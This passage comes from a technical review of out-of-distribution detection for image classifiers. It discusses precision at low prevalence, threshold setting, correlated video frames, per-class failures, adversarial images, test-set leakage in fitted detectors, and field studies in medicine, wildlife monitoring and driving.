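| 1 in 100 | 3,560 | 49,500 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 356 | 49,950 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36 | 49,995 | 0.07% |

Fi-ImageNet-1K is unusually hard, but easier OOD images wouldn't help much. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 OOD images, only 2% of its alarms would be correct, because the usual threshold also flags 5% of the ID images. If it caught 356 OOD images, it could flag only 356 ID images, or 0.036% of them, for half its alarms to be correct. A threshold that strict would also catch far fewer OOD images. Still, an image flagged at the usual threshold is seven times as likely to be OOD as a randomly chosen one.

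AUROC doesn't reflect any of this, because it doesn't depend on how rare OOD images are. It also gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, although an operator can tolerate only the lowest. Suppose a detector ranks every OOD image as more suspicious than 99% of the ID images but less suspicious than the remaining 1%. Its AUROC is 99%, which is excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. But in the stream of a million, a reviewer who starts with the most suspicious images would see 9,990 ID images before the first OOD one.

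*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows this effect in a detector outside computer vision. The detector's precision was 91% on a pool where 82% of the items were positive. On a pool where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%, and the formula had predicted 17.7%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images are generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be right, compared with 13% for an ensemble with 9.4 times the false-positive rate.

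Small tests also can't measure a low false-alarm rate. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a filter that rejects anything other than a brain scan. The test used 50 MRI images and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays, and the filter's only mistake was a false alarm. One false alarm in 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 11%. If the rate really is 2% and one input in 1,000 is not a brain scan, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct even if the filter caught every such input. The paper calls this benchmark preliminary and lists CT scans and damaged MRI slices as harder cases to add.

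### Choosing a threshold

Without a sample of the anomalies, an operator can still base the threshold on how many alarms people can check. If a system handles 100,000 images a day and a reviewer can look at 200, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.2%. The operator scores a held-out set of ordinary images and sets the threshold just above the lowest 0.2% of the scores.

A threshold that rejects only 0.2% of familiar images depends on very few of them, just the 100 lowest-scoring images in a held-out set of 50,000, or the lowest two in a set of 1,000. Those few images also have to show classes the model was trained on. In ImageNet's validation set, 3.8% of images show none of the 1,000 classes, which is 19 times the share the threshold is meant to reject. A good detector would give many of them low scores, which would push the threshold far too low.

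A threshold set to send a reviewer 200 familiar images a day limits only false alarms. The operator still doesn't know how many unfamiliar images get through. The number of false alarms also stays at 200 only while familiar images keep looking the same. If a new camera lowers their scores so that 2% fall below the threshold, the reviewer gets 2,000 a day.

Some systems compute several scores and reject an image if any one of them crosses its threshold. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray classifier that uses four such scores, with thresholds based on ID images. For an X-ray of a foot, the classifier output "No finding", but three of the four scores crossed their thresholds and the system rejected the image. This rule makes misses less likely but increases false alarms. If each score flagged 5% of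 ordinary X-rays, the four together would flag between 5% and 20%, depending on how much the flagged images overlap.

Detectors can raise too many false alarms to be practical. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors on surveillance video and found a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour at thresholds that caught 90% of the anomalous frames. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the detectors flagged most of the footage. The median was still 26,406 when the detectors were tested on footage from the same dataset they were fitted on.

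How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the stream of a million, the detector prevents 356 misses but causes 49,950 unnecessary checks, so it is better than no detector only if a miss is more than 140 times as bad as an unnecessary check. In a hospital, a miss might easily be that much worse, but the detector helps only if staff keep reading its alerts. *TRIAGE*, a review of medical AI, lists alert fatigue and work overload among the harms that such systems can cause.

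In theory, the operator should flag an image if the probability p that it is OOD satisfies

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where the C's are the two costs. MaxLogit doesn't supply p. Converting a logit into that probability requires knowing how rare OOD images are and what scores they tend to get, and an operator usually knows neither.

The harm from errors can also build up over time. *Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) describes a wildlife camera with a small classifier that uploads any frame it doesn't recognise to a large model. The large model names the species, and the system then trains the small classifier to recognise it. A false alarm wastes battery power on an upload. A miss gives the animal the wrong name and stops the system from learning the species, so the camera may make the same mistake again. In a car, both errors are serious, because braking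 hard for a shadow can cause a collision too.

### When the images come from a video

Most image benchmarks treat their images as independent, but a camera films the same object many times. At ten frames a second, a sofa on the road that is in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames. If the errors were independent, a detector that misses 64.4% of single images would miss the sofa in all 30 frames only about twice in a million cases. If the same feature of the sofa causes the miss every time, the chance of missing it in all 30 is still 64.4%. Real cases lie somewhere in between, and an operator can't work out where from a benchmark of single photographs.

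False alarms cluster in the same way. An odd-looking but familiar truck may cause 30 alarms in a row, and a person can dismiss them all at a glance. Counting frames, as the surveillance figures do, therefore overstates the reviewer's work.

Repeated frames also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 frames come from 100 sequences of ten, and the errors within a sequence have a correlation of 0.8. The frames then provide about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or 122, independent ones. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a study of camera-trap classifiers, accounts for this in its confidence intervals by resampling whole camera sites or image sequences (5,632 in total) instead of single images.

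A detector can also use the repetition by adding up evidence over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for a system that predicts how road users will move. Its method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, which AUROC on single images doesn't measure. The delay was 8.2 time steps with advance information about how the data would change and 12.4 without it. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 11 metres in the first case and 17 in the second.

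*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports delay and errors at a fixed threshold for this reason. It also shows that AUROC can mislead on data that unfold over time. In clean runs of a simulated lunar lander, labelling the later part of each run "anomalous" produced an AUROC of 67.5%, although nothing had gone wrong, because the detector's scores drifted during the run. Scores from a street camera could drift in the same way as night falls.

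### Failures that an average hides

A detector can have a decent average score and still fail on almost every image of one kind of object. A ViT using the Mahalanobis distance accepted nearly all of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, although it accepted only 27.5% of the images in an average class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it also did badly on several other classes.

| OOD class | Similar training class | Accepted as ID |
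|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

These five classes account for nearly a quarter of the average. The average does not reflect how well the detector would perform in a coastal survey where fur seals are the only new animal. If the 1,000 OOD images in the stream of a million were all fur seals, this detector would catch about 20 of them and still raise 49,950 false alarms.

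Changing the network doesn't reliably help. A ConvNeXt with the same distance score rarely did better on the classes that were hard for the ViT, and it failed on some classes that the ViT handled well, such as the long-tailed silverfish. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results for every class, so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them.

"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" includes 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images of one simple kind, such as noise, stripes, shuffled pixels or a single colour. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. The all-black and all-white images are the most practical, because a broken or covered camera could produce them.

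Several strong detectors accepted black, white or grey frames. With a ConvNeXt, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them, with or without extra pretraining. With a pretrained ViT, the Mahalanobis distance rejected them all, but ViM accepted every white frame and 46% of the grey ones. Each of these two detectors failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Mahalanobis++ didn't have this problem in Müller and Hein's tests.

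MaxLogit did better here, passing all 17 tests with two ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It failed two tests with a SwinV2 and seven with a DeiT3, but none of those failures involved a black or white frame. The familiarity hypothesis would predict that blank frames cause no failures, because they have no familiar features, such as fur or wheels, to raise a logit. MSP also rejected the blank frames, but with a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K it accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes.

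An engineer can catch a blank frame without these detectors by checking whether the pixels vary. Passing the tests is also weak evidence of how well a detector rejects unfamiliar real objects. Two CLIP models with the MCM score failed at most one test each, yet they accepted 67% and 80% of the NINCO images.

### Images chosen to deceive

Most benchmarks use images collected without regard to the detector under test. Someone who wants to get an image past a detector will choose or alter it with that detector in mind, so the detector's worst-case performance matters more than its average. The simplest attack uses an unaltered image. For example, an attacker who knows that a detector wrongly accepts nearly all images of fur seals can show it one of those.

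Altering the pixels is more powerful. With a copy of the network, an attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel to raise the largest logit. Each change can be too small to notice because the effects of many changes add up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If changing each by one brightness level added an average of 0.00004 to the logit, the total increase would be about 6. This would raise the MaxLogit of the unfamiliar object in the earlier example from 8 to about 14, above the dog's 12. ODIN uses small pixel changes to move its score, and an attacker can repeat that step as often as needed. Other detectors that compute a score from the network's logits or features are open to the same kind of attack.

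A high AUROC on natural photographs is no evidence that a detector can withstand deliberate attacks, since nobody optimised those photographs to get a high score. ImageNet-O comes closest, but it consists of existing photographs chosen because they fooled one network. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite research, some of it their own, on detectors with provable guarantees against small pixel changes. These guarantees only cover changes up to a fixed size, so they don't protect against someone who shows the camera a different object.

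### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Developers often use OOD images to choose a detector's settings. As a safeguard, they usually fit the detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on others from the same dataset. This catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset, for example by flagging anything that looks like a flower because all the OOD images show plants.

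In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared detector performance with and without images from the test dataset in the fitting data. They used 11 ImageNet networks and the five OOD test sets of OpenOOD v1.5. Under the usual protocol, they fitted the detector on half of a test set and scored it on the held-out half. Under the stricter one, they fitted it only on images from the other four sets and scored it on the same held-out half. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with six architectures and six OOD sets, and reported all results as AUROC.

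| What they fitted | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation set | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
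| Linear fit on the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

VarRatio, the paper's own score, compares an image's distance to the nearest class with how much its distances to all the classes vary. It has nothing to tune, so both protocols give the same result.

The linear fit on the features looks almost perfect under the usual protocol but does worse on a dataset held out from fitting. The drop is even larger at a fixed threshold. With 95% of ID images accepted, the ImageNet fit missed 5.0% of the OOD images under the usual protocol and 35.3% with the dataset held out. On CIFAR-100, the held-out result was 6 points below the score that needs no fitting.

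The reason is partly geometric. A linear fit looks for differences along one direction in the feature space. For a given OOD dataset, the best direction runs from the average ID image to the average image of that dataset. Call this displacement Δ, measured in units of the spread within each group. A fit on other datasets uses the direction that those datasets share, at an angle θ to Δ, so the separation between the groups shrinks by

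$$\lVert \Delta \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

If Δ has length 2 and the angle is 60°, the separation falls from 2 to 1 and the AUROC from 92% to 76%. Lee and Kang found that this formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

The angle depends on whether the fit has information about which class an image resembles. An experiment showed this using a linear fit on the distances from an image to all the class averages, in one of two forms. In the first, each distance stayed attached to its class, so the fit could learn that images near "daisy" tend to be OOD. In the second, the distances were sorted by size, which removes the class names but keeps the numbers. On ImageNet, holding out the dataset lowered performance by 8.3 points in the first form and 3.1 in the second.

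OOD data can still be useful for fitting. On ImageNet, the linear fit beat VarRatio by 2.5 points on datasets left out of the fitting. Held-out results also improved with each dataset that Lee and Kang added to the fitting data, and were still improving when there were no more datasets to add. More than half of the ImageNet fitting data came from the heavily contaminated SSB-hard, so a cleaner collection might give better results.

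Choosing one constant on a designated validation set did not inflate scores, so this common practice seems sound. Choosing the constant without any OOD data is harder. Lee and Kang tried a published method that retrains the classifier on some of its classes and uses the rest as stand-ins for OOD data. On CIFAR-100, the chosen constant varied about tenfold depending on which classes were held out, and the detector that used it did worse than VarRatio.

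MaxLogit has nothing to fit, so it scores the same under both protocols, and a published MaxLogit result can't be inflated in this way. That is an advantage when comparing it with a fitted method, but it doesn't make MaxLogit a good detector. Over the 11 ImageNet networks, its average AUROC was 80.8%, compared with 82.0% for MSP, 87.3% for Mahalanobis++ and 89.1% for VarRatio, though it missed fewer OOD images than MSP at the usual threshold (58.5% against 61.5%). A researcher who tries twenty untuned scores on the test sets and publishes the best one has also done some tuning, even though none of the scores has a constant to fit.

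### Evidence from hospitals, wildlife cameras and roads

The most direct field evidence comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model already used in a hospital to outline the liver in CT scans. The scans came from the routine care of 400 patients in an internal database and 100 in an external one. Three readers judged whether each outline would need major edits, so the study tests failure detection. The model failed on 13 internal scans and 5 external ones, often because of an enlarged liver, large cysts or metastases.

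The false-alarm counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Detector | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Internal false alarms (of 387) | Internal AUROC | External failures caught (of 5) | External false alarms (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7 | 77 | 64% | 2 | 46 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 55% | 0 | 38 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 143 | 78% | 5 | 44 |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 13 | 46 | 97% | 5 | 22 |

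Pairwise Surface DSC, the team's own method, uses five copies of the network, each trained on a different part of the data, and measures how much of the surfaces they outline lie within 2 millimetres of each other. It caught every failure, with an AUROC of 97% on the internal scans. But only 13 of its 59 internal alarms were correct, because failures were rare.

MSP and energy did badly, although there were so few failures that their AUROCs are very uncertain (45 to 80% for MSP and 35 to 75% for energy). Bennett and colleagues didn't test MaxLogit. The energy result is a hint that MaxLogit might do badly too, since the two scores are closely related, but outlining one organ is very different from the thousand-class setting in which MaxLogit did better than MSP.

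The team used another 400 patients to choose the thresholds, including 52 whose scans the model had failed on. They picked the threshold that maximised the share of failures caught minus the share of good scans flagged. This rule doesn't account for how rare failures are, and the failure rate was 13% among these patients but 3% in the internal test. Bennett and colleagues say that finding failures by hand is impractical at scale, and that an updated model may need new thresholds and therefore a new search for failures. The study was also retrospective, so it can't show whether the alarms would have changed anyone's treatment.

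Other medical evidence is further from practice. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* used stored data to test a lung-cancer system on new classes: 698 slides from 631 patients with other cancers. *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy*, a review of software that generates CT images for planning radiotherapy, found limited evidence that OOD measures identify clinically important errors. It also warns that aggregate figures can hide an invented structure or a misplaced tumour boundary in a single patient. *TRIAGE* recommends silent deployment, in which a model runs on live cases but doctors don't see its output. Testing a detector this way would let its developers measure the real false-alarm rate before anyone had to act on its alarms.

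In wildlife monitoring, a new location can be as much of a problem as a new species. Rastikerdar and colleagues report that SpeciesNet, a classifier with over 2,000 labels, was 93.7% accurate at Serengeti sites represented in its training data but 69.2% accurate at unseen sites in Nkhotakota, Malawi. Its labels included every species in the Nkhotakota test, so even a perfect new-class detector would have flagged none of the errors there. The term "open-set" can also mislead. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) uses it for a longer list of 1,096 candidate species, which made every model less accurate, and not for the rejection of unknown species.

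SpeciesNet and other widely used wildlife models don't detect animals outside their training classes by default. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says they can't, which is too strong if taken literally, because anyone with access to a classifier's logits can compute MSP or MaxLogit. In a plankton-imaging project with the same limitation, the network had to put every bit of debris and every camera artefact into a known class, sometimes with extreme confidence. *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks* describes adding classes for debris as only a temporary solution, because new odd shapes cause the same problem.

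*Scout* comes closer to a field trial of new-class detection. Rastikerdar and colleagues replayed recordings from 30 cameras in time order, without letting the system see later images. On species outside its starting list, the system was right 53.7 to 59.1% of the time, compared with 56.5 to 65.1% when the large model saw every image. The system used 59 to 71% less energy. These figures reflect the combined effect of the detector, the large model's naming and the retraining, so they don't isolate the detector's contribution.

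The recent evidence for driving still comes from benchmarks. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows MaxLogit marking tree trunks as unfamiliar in laser scans of a forest, a false alarm that could stop a car on an empty road. The developers of a rival method chose the scenes, so the scenes don't show how often such false alarms happen.

None of these studies isolates the effect of an OOD detector in real use. An accident report could do so only if the investigators recovered the detector's score and threshold and determined what the vehicle would have done after an alarm. A finding that the vehicle misidentified an object isn't enough, because a detector might have flagged the object too late, or the designers might have set the system to ignore the alarm because the detector flagged so many harmless objects.
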